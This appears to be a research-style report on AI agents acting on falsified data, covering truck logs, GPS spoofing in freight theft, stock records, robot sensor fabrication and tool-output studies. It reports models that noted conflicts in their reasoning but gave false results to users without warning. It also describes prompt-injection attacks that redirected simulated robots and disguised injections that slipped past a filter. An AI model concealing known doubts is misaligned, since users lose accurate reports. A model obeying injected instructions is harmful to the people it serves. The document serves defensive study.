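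Jepson and colleagues recommend placing a gateway between the logging device and the diagnostic port to block dangerous commands to the engine. The gateway would protect the truck from the device, but it wouldn't protect the agent from a false log that the device sends to the company's servers. Signed software, which they also recommend, would protect both.

The problem extends beyond one model because many sellers put their own brand on the same hardware. About 880 logging devices are on the official register, but the researchers found only a few tens of distinct designs among them. A fleet that buys two brands to compare their data may therefore get the same hardware, with the same flaw, from both.

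Suppose a driver has driven for eight hours and a compromised device shows three. US rules allow 11 hours of driving before a long rest, so he has three hours left, but the record shows eight. An agent assigning a six-hour load could choose him. The driver knows how long he has driven and can refuse, but he won't if he falsified the log himself to earn more.

The table extends this reasoning to the other records. The effects are inferences, since the Colorado study did not test them.

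| Record | If it looks better than the truth | If it looks worse than the truth | Who could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's hours | The agent assigns a run that the driver can't legally finish | The agent gives the load to another driver | The driver |
| Fuel | The agent plans no stop, and the truck may run out | The agent sends the truck on a needless detour | The driver, if the fuel gauge on the dashboard is correct |
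| Trailer temperature | The agent accepts spoiled food | The agent rejects sound food | Whoever unloads the trailer and measures the food |
| Engine faults | The agent postpones a repair, and the truck may break down | The agent takes a sound truck off the road | The driver or a mechanic |

Trailer temperature often comes from a separate sensor, so someone who controls only the logging device may not be able to change it. But it is the record a driver is least likely to check, because the trailer stays closed during the trip.

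### False positions in freight theft

Of these records, the best evidence of criminal falsification is for position. Since June 2026, thieves have stolen more than $100 million of equipment on its way to data centers, according to an NBC News investigation summarized in RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026). In one of the largest thefts, they falsified the tracking coordinates to hide it from digital monitoring.

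The false coordinates come late in the scheme. The thieves first break into the accounts of freight brokers, who match shippers with trucking companies, and advertise loads that do not exist. When a trucking company responds, they send it a link that installs remote-control software. They then use that company's accounts to bid for real loads. The FBI (2026) described the same scheme in an April notice. In its account, a driver who may not know about the fraud collects the goods, and the thieves later move them to a truck whose driver works with them.

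An agent that books carriers could therefore make its mistake before the truck moves. The bid comes from a real company's account, perhaps one with years of good deliveries, but an impostor is using it. Trade groups call this a fictitious pickup when the thief collects a load by posing as the carrier. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) reports that such pickups remain a threat and that the average value of a documented cargo theft rose about 72% to $448,456 in the first nine months of the year.

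Thieves can falsify a truck's position in at least three ways. A tracker calculates its position from satellite signals that are very weak when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. The tracker then works correctly but reports a false position. This is satellite position spoofing in the strict sense. Someone who controls the tracker, or the account that receives its data, can also enter invented coordinates without any radio equipment. Finally, a thief could move the tracker to another truck, where it would correctly report its own position but no longer that of the original truck.

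The reports do not make clear which method the thieves used. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which draws on the same NBC investigation, describes spoofed GPS signals. The RNTF summary's wording, "Tracking coordinates were spoofed", could equally mean that the thieves entered invented coordinates, which might be easier if they already controlled a trucking company's accounts. The difference matters to a defender because a receiver that detects imitation signals cannot detect coordinates that someone typed in, and securing the account does not stop someone with a transmitter.

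Either way, the thieves gain time. Suppose a truck leaves on an eight-hour trip and the thieves divert it after one hour. With correct positions, an agent could notice within minutes that the truck had left its route, and call the driver or the police. If the false positions continue along the planned route, the agent has no reason to act until the truck fails to arrive, seven hours later. Until then, it will keep confirming the unloading slot and telling the customer that the shipment is on time.

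Correct tracker positions help to recover stolen goods. TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware* reports that in June police near Chicago found a stolen trailer with its tracker still transmitting. The trailer held about $300,000 of copper wire, which had apparently come from Alabama.

Nobody seems to know how often thieves falsify positions. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, says it knows of no US statistics. It cites a survey in which 71% of shipping professionals called jamming and spoofing a top concern, but this measures worry rather than incidents. It also cites a 2020 estimate by Mexico's government that thieves used interference devices in 85% of cargo thefts there. That figure includes jammers, which block the satellite signal and leave the tracker with no position rather than a false one. An agent can treat a missing position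 as a warning, but tunnels and covered yards also cause gaps, so it cannot raise an alarm at every one.

The 2026 theft is closer to deceiving an AI agent than any of the till or scanner cases. The thieves sent false data to a monitoring system so that it would not raise an alarm, and AI agents now track loads at companies such as C.H. Robinson. The RNTF summary does not mention an AI agent, so the thieves may have deceived older software or a person watching a map.

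### Errors in stock records without an attacker

Anyone looking for falsified stock records has to find them among many honest mistakes. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Each record gives the stock of one product in one store, and an error of one item is enough to make it wrong. Kang and Gershwin (2004) report that 20% of the records in what appears to be the same set differed from the real stock by six items or more.

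Later figures are similar. The ECR Group, a retail research group, reports that earlier studies found 65% to 80% of records were wrong. *On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* (Glock, Syntetos and Rekik, December 2025) says 50% to 70% of products have wrong records at any time. Both publications rely partly on the 2008 study, so their figures are not fully independent. Retailers may have improved since then, but errors still cost them money. Glock and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which correcting the records raised sales by 4% to 11%.

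A falsified record is hard to detect statistically when many records are already wrong. Suppose 65 of a shop's 100 records are wrong and an intruder falsifies ten at random. On average, six or seven of those ten were already wrong, so the total rises only to about 68 or 69. A manager tracking the monthly error rate would probably attribute the rise to chance.

The measures retailers use to check stock records can hide the direction of an error. Glock and colleagues interviewed 25 retail executives and reviewed 37 academic papers, and found that simple right-or-wrong measures were the most common. Only nine of the 47 uses of a measure in the papers showed whether the record was too high or too low. A defender needs to know the direction because it determines whether the agent orders too little or too much. Honest errors go both ways, so a run of errors in one direction on expensive products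 is worth investigating.

Adding up the differences between recorded and actual stock shows whether the records are too high or too low overall, but opposite errors can cancel out completely. In an example from Glock and colleagues, one product has two items more than its record shows and two others have one item fewer each, so the total error is zero even though all three records are wrong. An intruder who raises one record and lowers another by the same amount would leave that total unchanged.

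The 2008 study also suggests where falsification would stand out. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in error, and differences between stores for 2.7%. If stores normally differ this little, one whose records suddenly become much worse than the others' should attract attention, whether the cause is a compromised gateway or a careless new manager. A few altered records would not stand out in a product category that is always unreliable. These percentages come from one retailer, so another company would need to measure its own.

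Automatic ordering can also let an error in the stock record persist. Kang and Gershwin describe stores where a computer uses only the stock record to decide how much to order. If the record shows a few items but the shelf is empty, nobody can buy the product, so no sale lowers the record and the computer never reorders. An AI agent that relies on the same record would also fail to reorder unless it noticed that sales had stopped, so an intruder would need to falsify the record only once.

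Staff usually correct a wrong stock record by counting the shelf, and DeHoratius and Raman found that auditing practices reduce these errors. But staff often count with the same handheld scanners that record receipts and picks, so an intruder who controls those scanners can falsify the count too.

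## What happens when a robot's sensor data are fabricated?

In most published tests, the robot acts on the fabricated data. In a simulation from June 2026, a language model that received false distances from a laser sensor turned or stopped its robot in all 90 runs, although nothing stood in the way. Researchers have also misled physical robots and their sensors with false position data and false laser signals. But nobody appears to have published such a test on a physical warehouse robot directed by a language model, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

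A false distance reading can change a robot's next movement, which leaves staff almost no time to notice the error, whereas a false stock count usually leads to a bad order hours later.

### How a language model reads a sensor

Software between the sensors and the model first turns measurements into something the model can read:

- A laser range sensor measures the distance to the nearest object in each direction, for example once for every degree of a circle. Software can group these distances into a few sectors and describe each as clear or blocked.
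- A camera produces an image. A text-recognition program can extract the words on signs and labels, or a vision model can describe the scene.
- A microphone records speech, and a speech-recognition program writes it down.

Another program combines these descriptions with the robot's task, its stored notes and its safety rules. The model replies with a plan, which other software translates into motor commands. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, mapped one such system and found six places where data enter or leave a protected part of it. They also found that nothing between the user's request and the motors independently checks whether a command makes sense.

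Robot designs differ in how much the model decides. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), a robot guide dog's software lists obstacles and the planned path as text, and the model explains the route to a blind user. In *Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (2026), the model chooses where to go, and the robot's existing navigation software drives it there. A false obstacle would make the guide dog's explanation wrong and might lead the other robot's model to choose the wrong destination. If the model also chooses each movement, a false obstacle can stop the robot.

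### Hidden instructions on a simulated robot

The June 2026 study tested a model that chose the movements of a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. The robot ran ROS 2, an open-source framework that lets a robot's software components exchange messages. The study covered the robot's camera, microphone and laser range sensor.

In the largest experiment, the robot had to drive to one zone, and injected text instructions were meant to send it to another. One variant openly told the model to abandon its task, while two others relied on the layout of the text. The author ran each variant 100 times on each of five models. Without an attack, every model chose the right zone every time.

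| Model | Size (billions of parameters) | Open instruction | Layout variant A | Layout variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages show how often the attack succeeded. Model size did not predict resistance, since the smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama failed every time, while two mid-sized models ignored the open instruction. The author suspects that training taught those two models to resist phrases typical of such attacks, but did not test this.

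DeepSeek's 61% probably understates its weakness to that variant, because in 15 of the 100 runs the model's server took more than eight seconds to reply, and the study did not count those runs as successes. The attack succeeded in 72% of the other 85 runs. The number of runs also mattered, because after five runs each, every model had looked either completely immune or completely vulnerable.

The microphone experiment used only DeepSeek, with 30 runs per variant. Speech recognition transcribed one spoken instruction with a 92% word error rate, but the model still followed it in 29 runs, and the other run timed out. In the camera test, text recognition could read five test images, and a filter blocked the four that contained injected instructions. This is better evidence about the filter than about how a model responds to a misleading sign.

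### Fabricated distances

The range-sensor experiment contained no hidden instructions. The author divided the robot's surroundings into eight sectors and replaced some of the true distances, 3.5 meters, with false ones of 0.3 meters. DeepSeek was again the only model, with 30 runs for each variant:

- With all sectors clear, the robot drove forward.
- With a false obstacle in front, it turned left in all 30 runs.
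- With false obstacles on every side, it stopped in all 30.
- With the front clear and false obstacles in the other seven sectors, it also stopped in all 30.

A robot should turn away from an obstacle, so the 100% success rate is less alarming than it sounds. A simple program with fixed rules would probably have reacted the same way to the first two sets of false distances. Kessler and Bader (2026), in *Investigating Data Injection and Localization Spoofing in ROS2 Mobile Robotics*, inserted nonexistent objects into a simulated robot's sensor data without involving a language model.

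In the last variant, DeepSeek treated the robot as boxed in even though the path ahead was open. A rule that checked only the front would have let the robot continue. An attacker may therefore not need to falsify the readings in every direction to immobilize a robot, although the number of directions needed could change with another model or other instructions.

### Why the filter and the logs raised no alarm

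The study's filter checked for hidden instructions in two stages. Fixed rules flagged messages with suspicious words and patterns, and a second language model judged some of the flagged messages. The filter stopped all the known attacks, but when the author disguised 19 injected texts, five got through. Two of those five redirected the robot in 58 of 60 runs.

The filter also accepted all 20 harmless commands in a small test, but each named only one zone. One of the filter's rules blocks any message that names both zones, so in a warehouse it might reject an ordinary request to carry a pallet from one zone to the other.

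None of this helps against fabricated distances, which, like false sales figures, contain no instructions. The distances also bypassed the filter because it examined task messages, and they went into the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

As with the false milk order, the log would look normal, showing obstacles on every side followed by a command to stop. If an agent managing the warehouse then read that the robot was blocked, it might send a second robot down another aisle and promise the customer a later delivery, and both decisions would also look justified.

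In separate tests on four vision-language models, short false safety warnings in a robot's audio could make the robot halt. When instructions to be more skeptical reduced this effect, they also tended to weaken the response to real hazards.

### How much weight the simulation can bear

I think the range-sensor result demonstrates a design flaw well but is a poor estimate of how often real robots would fail. The test had no live sensor feed, even from the simulator. A program published invented measurements, so the model never had to reconcile them with ordinary sensor noise or a camera image. The controller also placed the distances among its trusted instructions, which gave the model no reason to doubt them. The author acknowledges that a 100% success rate is expected under those conditions.

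The choice of models also limits the text results. Four of the five date from 2024 or 2025, and three have eight billion parameters or fewer. Newer models may resist hidden instructions better, but they would not necessarily be better at recognizing false distances, because that requires other evidence about the room. Researchers have used false tool results to test separately whether agents notice when data contradict other evidence.

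Someone who can publish false distances inside an unprotected robot can probably publish motor commands too, so they may have no need to deceive the model. The paper acknowledges that the attack requires access to the robot's network or messaging software, which attackers won't always have, but says it works without changing the robot's application code.

I think a stronger answer is that false distances make the controller issue the harmful command itself. A motor command sent directly by an intruder may have no matching decision in the controller's log. On a robot with well-designed permissions, a compromised sensor component might be allowed to publish distances but not to drive the motors, so fabricated data would be the attacker's only way to move the robot.

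### What authenticated messages would stop

ROS 2 has security features that can authenticate and encrypt messages between components. Each protected component, or group of components, holds a private key and a certificate that identifies it to the others. A signed permissions file lists which kinds of message it may send and receive. With these features working, an outsider on the network could not pose as the laser sensor to publish false distances, or alter real ones in transit. According to the June study, the features would have prevented the unauthorized messages that the range attack depended on.

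According to the ROS 2 documentation, this protection is off by default, even when the necessary security files are present, so operators have to switch it on. A component with faulty settings will also start without protection unless the operator has chosen strict enforcement. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that security adds some work to every message, which matters for robots that exchange control messages 100 to 1,000 times a second. The survey also describes three design flaws, published in 2022, that could let a participant keep access it should have lost.

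Even without such flaws, a compromised robot can sign false data, just as a compromised till can. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Seeing is Not Believing*, using a physical robot arm with ROS 2 security enabled. They altered the data before the security software signed them, so the false data carried a genuine signature. The arm made unauthorized movements while the operator's screen showed it doing its assigned job. The attack succeeded in all 200 runs, 100 with security on and 100 with it off. The best of four automatic detectors caught 13% of the attempts.

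Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had put malicious code on the robot's computer through a third-party software package. That is plausible, because robot developers often download ready-made packages. Packages from outside the main verified publishers accounted for about 10% of the 74.7 million downloads the researchers counted, though the researchers do not suggest that these packages are malicious. They propose having a protected chip sign each measurement at the sensor, before other software can access it.

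Other gaps remain around the messaging system. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, describe three of them:

- A tampered security package can steal a robot's credentials, so that an attacker's false messages pass as authentic.
- An attacker between a vacuum robot and its cloud-hosted model can remove obstacles from the data or replace the model's safe answer with an unsafe command. Securing messages inside the robot does not protect this outside connection.
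- One compromised robot can send false information to the rest of its fleet.

The review found limited work on strengthening robots' messaging software but many systems that monitor a robot's plans and actions as it runs.

Authentication also offers little protection against an attacker who delays messages instead of falsifying them. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026), a physical robot had to prove its hardware identity before joining the fleet's network. Flooding the network still made the robot steer late, take wide turns and leave its planned path.

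### Tests on physical robots

The physical experiment closest to the simulation also used a TurtleBot3. Jun Ueda and Hyukbin Kwon at Georgia Tech altered both the commands sent to the robot and the positions it reported back, so the robot followed a different path while its controller received data showing it on course (Troha, 2026, *Georgia Tech Researchers Expose Hidden Cybersecurity Risk in Mobile Robots*). Standard detection methods failed because the false positions matched what the controller expected. The researchers propose a mathematical signature of the robot's state that is harder to imitate, but attackers could eventually learn it by observation.

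That test did not include a language model. A model choosing the robot's destinations would probably have been misled too, because it would have received the same false position. In a warehouse, the robot could enter an aisle where people are working while the agent's records show it somewhere else.

Attackers can also deceive a laser sensor from outside, without access to the robot's software. Many mobile robots work out their position by comparing laser measurements with a map. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers used equipment that can follow a target up to 50 meters away to shine false laser signals at a moving ground robot. The robot's estimated position was wrong by several meters. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of nearly 100% against three positioning programs in tests with a sensor rig built to resemble a mobile robot.

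As with a swapped barcode, the device works correctly, so signing its measurements would not help. An error of several meters could put a stock-counting robot in the wrong aisle and cause it to assign a correct count to the wrong shelf. The attacker must be within range of the robot, which is harder inside a locked warehouse than on a public street.

### Safety checks that use the same data

Many proposed defenses check the model's plan before the robot carries it out. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds, including formal safety rules, a second model that reviews the plan, and controllers that adjust dangerous movements. One system of formal rules cut unsafe actions from over 90% to under 2.5%. But the survey concentrates on attacks against the model's reasoning. When sensor data are fabricated, a rule about avoiding people can only protect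 those who appear in the data.

*Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose software draws the laser measurements as a map and sends the map to the model with a camera image. Before the robot moves forward, a fixed rule checks that the measured distance to each obstacle near its path, minus the length of the move, is at least a set safety margin.

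Suppose the margin is 0.5 meters and the model orders a move of 2 meters toward a wall 1 meter away. The rule calculates 1 − 2 = −1 and rejects the move. If an attacker changes the measured distance to 3 meters, the rule calculates 3 − 2 = 1 and approves the move, and the robot hits the wall. The rule works well against a hidden instruction to drive forward when the measured distance is true, but it doesn't protect the robot when that distance is false.

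The rule would not have caught the attacks in the June study either. Zhang and colleagues apply it only to forward moves because they consider turning and stopping inherently safe, but the false distances made the simulated robot turn or stop. A stopped robot is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an aisle. A bumper switch or a separately connected camera could give the safety check independent evidence, provided the attacker does not control that sensor too.

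## Do AI agents notice that their data are false?

AI agents often do not notice that their data are false, and when they do, they may still use the data. In tests published in 2026, agents frequently repeated false results from their tools, even on questions the same models could answer correctly without a tool. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a result looked wrong but still gave it to the user without a warning.

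Researchers ran these tests on software tools such as web search, code execution and database queries. No test used a till, a tank gauge or a tracker, so any conclusion about operational devices is an inference.

### How researchers falsify a tool's answer

In most of the tests, the tool runs normally, but a program changes its answer before the agent receives it, and the agent sees no error message. The researchers know the true answer, so they can count how often the false one appears in the agent's final reply. An intruder on a shop's gateway who changes 20 cartons to 50 alters the data behind the milk order in the same way.

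*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents repeat false results from three kinds of tool. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026), tools return false results for calculations on business data, but the data are left intact so that an agent can go back and check. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares false results with no results. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that behave well during a trial and do harm afterward.

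| Study | Tasks and models | What was false | Comparison | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 418 factual questions, summaries of 45 documents, 300 calculations; 14 models | Search results, another model's summaries, output of a code tool | True results, and no tool | The strongest models took only a 90-question search test |
| Tao and Yin | 118 questions about small tables; a GPT model in three agent frameworks | Totals, rankings, labels, column meanings | The same question with a true result | Invented tables of 12 rows or fewer |
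| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 300 questions per test; Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-4o | Retrieved pages, calculator results | True results, and no results | Older models; the calculator test was a pilot |
| Yan and colleagues | 1,970 decisions to execute or reject a tool call; GPT-5.4 and several trained defenses | The tool's apparent good behavior | Matched safe calls | Constructed cases, always with three trial calls |

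### How often false results reach the answer

Yang and colleagues measured how often agents that received false content included it in their final answers. When the content was plausible, such as a former German chancellor named in place of the current one, the average rate across the 14 models was 68.0% for web searches, 40.1% for summaries written by another model, and 35.5% for the output of the code tool.

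An agent searches the web because it may not have the answer, so accepting the results is often reasonable. The researchers therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. False search results still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of these cases, false summaries in 26.8% and false calculations in 33.5%. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, but several named Albert II after reading false search results.

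Agents also adopted absurd, unrelated answers, such as "11" as the name of the chancellor, in 12.6% of searches. When false arithmetic results had the correct sign, agents adopted 20.5% of them for addition but 64.4% for multiplication, probably because addition is easier for a model to check reliably without the tool.

Tao and Yin measured the effect of false results on whole tasks. Their GPT agents answered 92% to 99% of the questions correctly with true results, and 59% to 67% when the test was set up to falsify one result. The drop was 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework (the software that runs the model and passes its requests to tools). The effect on agents that actually receive false data is larger, because in 14% to 26% of the runs the agent never called the tool in a way that triggered the falsification.

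Agents notice explicit errors much more often than plausible false data. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models. They treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so perhaps half of the 58.8% were real detections.

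In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found a similar difference between missing and incomplete data. When the computer refused access to a file, agents honestly reported that they had no result in 78.1% of runs and gave a confident wrong answer in 15.3%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3%. In one run, the agent added up half of the sales rows and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The difference is like that between an intruder switching off a pump and falsifying its pressure reading.

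### Why an agent passes on a result it doubts

Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models had reported a false calculation, looking for doubts that never reached the user. A conflict appeared in the reasoning in 87.9% of these runs for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger one. In about two thirds or more of the runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value. Yet users received a warning in none of the smaller model's 355 runs and in only 12 of the larger model's 173.

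These percentages do not show how often doubt fails to help, because the researchers selected only runs that ended in a false answer and so left out any in which the model doubted the result and rejected it. GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit some doubts. Warnings were rare in almost every model. Across the search and calculation tests, 4.2% of the answers with false content included a warning, or 1.5% when one unusually cautious model is excluded.

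The models could often recognize the error, so the problem seems to be how they treat a tool's output. Six models adopted only 1.8% of the false calculations when the user supplied them in the prompt, compared with 40.2% when the code tool returned them. The two tests also differed in other ways, including that the prompt in the tool version told the agent to use the tool. An agent with that instruction may treat the tool's number as the required answer, even if its own calculation gives a different one.

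Agents also tend to give a number when they haven't been told they may decline. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count the records in a catalog that met two or three conditions. The catalog's software silently ignored or misread part of the request, so the count was wrong. A separate check then warned the agent that the count could not be right. With this warning, seven openly available models still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of runs on average, compared with 74.0% without it.

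The warning lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43. When a short addition to the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong counts fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same kind of permission without a warning changed almost nothing. The models apparently needed both a reason to doubt the number and an acceptable alternative to reporting it.

Cautious wording doesn't reliably show that an agent has become more careful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, runs with more expressions of uncertainty after the first search were more likely to fail. In an ordering system, the cautious wording may also be lost, because purchase orders usually have no field for the agent's doubts. A defender who saves the agent's reasoning might find the doubts there, but only if a person or program reads it before the order goes out.

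### Why swapped labels defeat checks on totals

Tao and Yin give the example of an agent that asks which store had the highest revenue. The true answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the falsified result attributes that amount to Store A. Because the amount is real and within the normal range, checking only its size does not reveal the error.

Swapping labels can also falsify stock data. Suppose the North shop has 10 cartons of milk, Central has 60 and South has 30. If an intruder swaps the labels of North and Central, the total is still 100, the average is still about 33, and the highest and lowest values are the same. An agent that recalculates the total will get the right answer and may conclude that the data are sound. It then sends milk to Central, which already has the most, while North runs out.

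To find the swap, the agent has to check which shop each number belongs to. It could reread the individual scans from North, if the intruder has not changed those too. In one of Tao and Yin's cases, a false result attached a correct change of −0.145 to the control group of an experiment instead of the treatment group. An ordinary agent repeated the error. An agent with instructions to check which group a number belonged to reread the original rows and corrected the label.

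Altered totals did more damage than swapped labels in the tests. Agents succeeded in 50% of tasks with altered totals and 59% with swapped labels, averaged over nine combinations of model and framework. Many agents checked nothing, so it made little difference which check would have worked. Swapped labels matter more to a defender who does add checks, because a company can reconcile its totals every night without noticing that the names of two tanks have been swapped.

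### Are false data worse than no data?

Zhang and colleagues included false data in every main comparison. They kept the agent, its instructions and its tools the same and changed only what the tools returned. The tools gave true results in one version, false results in another, and nothing useful in a third, so that the agent had to rely on what the model already knew.

| Test | True results | No results | False results |
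|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions that need several sources | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, the same kind of question | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging whether a claim is true | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school math with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The first two rows give a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

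These averages give a rough estimate of how often a search tool can return false results before a model would score higher without it. If a share *p* of GPT-4o's runs receive false results, its expected score with the tool is 65.8 × (1 − *p*) + 2.8 × *p*. This falls below 52.7, its score without results, once *p* exceeds about 0.21. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of question, the threshold is about 0.56. The stronger model gains less from the search tool, so a smaller share of false results cancels the benefit.

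The harm depended heavily on whether the misleading results continued. When only the first search returned misleading pages and later ones were true, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, far above its score without search results. A single wrong scan may therefore do little harm to an agent that scans again, but someone who controls the scanner can make every later scan wrong too.

### A tool that behaves well during a trial

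An agent might test a new tool before relying on it. Yan and colleagues built cases in which this caution can backfire. The agent makes three trial calls, and the tool gives mostly normal answers. The final call has real consequences, such as exporting a shared document with change tracking turned off. In the harmful version, the tool does damage only if the final call has a certain combination of settings. The matched safe version has the same task but restores a safeguard, such as a review.

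A defense receives the trial and the proposed last call, then decides whether to execute or reject that call. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, let through 22.2% of the harmful calls and rejected 80.4% of the safe ones. Three other defenses let through every harmful call.

The researchers then trained smaller language models to make this decision. Their software gave the models a list of signs from the trial, such as the number of warnings or mismatched identifiers, along with the settings of the last call. The best version let through 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of safe ones. Without this list, one trained model given only the settings of the last call rejected 89% of safe calls.

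On tools from outside its training set, the defense let through 2.4% of harmful calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of rejected calls that are safe. If 100 of every 10,000 calls were harmful, the defense would stop about 98 of them but also block about 2,500 of the 9,900 safe calls. Staff who had to review every blocked call would probably start approving them without looking.

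In this study, unlike the others, the harm comes from the last action rather than from a false value in an answer. The closest parallel among devices would be a hijacked tank gauge that reports true levels for months and then a false one on the night before a holiday. The trained defense might not help against such a gauge. In the study's detailed example, two of the three trial calls had already revealed mismatched data, but a patient intruder could avoid leaving such signs.

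### What prompts, labels and training achieve

The easiest defense is an extra instruction. Yang and colleagues tested several on six models and judged that telling the model to verify conflicting results with further tool calls gave the best balance. This instruction lowered the adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 70.0%, of false summaries from 39.0% to 35.2%, and of false calculations from 40.2% to 30.4%. Accuracy with true results stayed about the same.

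An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge worked better, reaching 67.6% against false search results and 29.3% against false summaries. But it also made the agents doubt true data, and their accuracy with true results fell from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for summaries. Zhang and colleagues gained 1.4 to 5.7 points by warning agents that tools may be unreliable. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result, but it did not improve detection.

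Checking again helps only if the agent gets true data the second time. Tao and Yin tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5. After one false result, the agent still solved 89% of the tasks. When it worked through each task a second time, with no instruction to verify, it solved all of them because the later results were true. It solved only 90% when told to check its first answer, and 97% when given a longer checklist. The second attempt roughly doubled the time per task, from 17 seconds to 36.

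In a smaller test, the researchers controlled the data an agent received on its second look. When those data were true, repeating the task gave the right answer 48 out of 48 times, and reviewing the first answer gave it 47 times. When the data were false wherever it mattered, both methods failed all 48 times. A compromised sensor is more like the second case, since reading it again usually produces the same false value.

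Zhang and colleagues also tried software that requests each result twice and discards it if the two copies differ too much. In the reported runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the software never accepted a false result, but it raised that model's score by less than six points. It lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by up to 4.8 points. When the software discarded a result, the agent had to answer from memory, which was often no better. The method also works only if a false result differs from one request to the next, so it would not catch a frozen gauge that repeats the same reading.

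Another approach is to tell the agent how far to trust a source. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to false search results and instructed six models to take them into account. Even when the label was "Low", the models adopted 70.3% of the false results, compared with 74.9% when it was "High". Every model adopted fewer false results with the "Low" label. The published comparison covers only false results, so it doesn't show how much true information agents would discard if it were wrongly labeled "Low".

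If this carries over to devices, it's a problem for any plan that relies on telling the agent about a device's condition. A note that a gauge has failed its security check resembles a "Low" label. An agent might mention the note in its reasoning and still use the gauge's reading to order fuel. No study here has tested labels based on a device's security.

Training has done little better so far. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of answers to the same false search result, rewarding the answer that did not adopt it. The rate at which the models adopted false results fell by 1.1 to 4.7 points, and their accuracy with true results also fell slightly. Other training methods reduced accuracy more or made some models adopt false results more often.

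Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a second, stronger model that monitored the agent, together with code that compared the agent's final answer with the tool results. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor needed more than six extra model calls per run. The code can catch an agent that misquotes its data or adds them up wrongly, but an answer that accurately repeats false data will pass the comparison.

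### Do stronger models do better?

Larger models generally adopted less false content in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the advantage was uneven. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of plausible false results, compared with an average of 68.0% in the main test, which had more questions. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length with closely related models that do not, and found that the reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often.

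In November, Dip and colleagues published the most recent detailed results, which cover three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of counts that were wrong when the catalog was faulty, and the number in brackets is the percentage that were correct when it worked properly.

| Model | No defense | Told to check the count itself | Warned by a separate check | Warned, and allowed to decline |
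|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 (98.6) | 2.5 (29.2) | 11.3 (77.8) | 2.3 (86.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 (93.1) | 3.9 (15.3) | 53.9 (68.1) | 35.9 (76.4) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 (84.7) | 6.9 (16.7) | 63.2 (69.4) | 45.1 (73.6) |
| Average of seven open models | 74.0 (84.9) | 56.2 (76.6) | 70.1 (86.3) | 18.2 (83.5) |

Sol was the most accurate of the three models when the catalog worked, but it was wrong more often than the other two when the catalog was faulty. A faulty count was consistent with the rest of the catalog's reply, so an agent that made no extra queries had no evidence of a fault. When warned, Sol usually acted on the warning, while Terra and Luna mostly did not. The models may therefore differ less in how well they spot false data than in how they respond to evidence that someone else provides.

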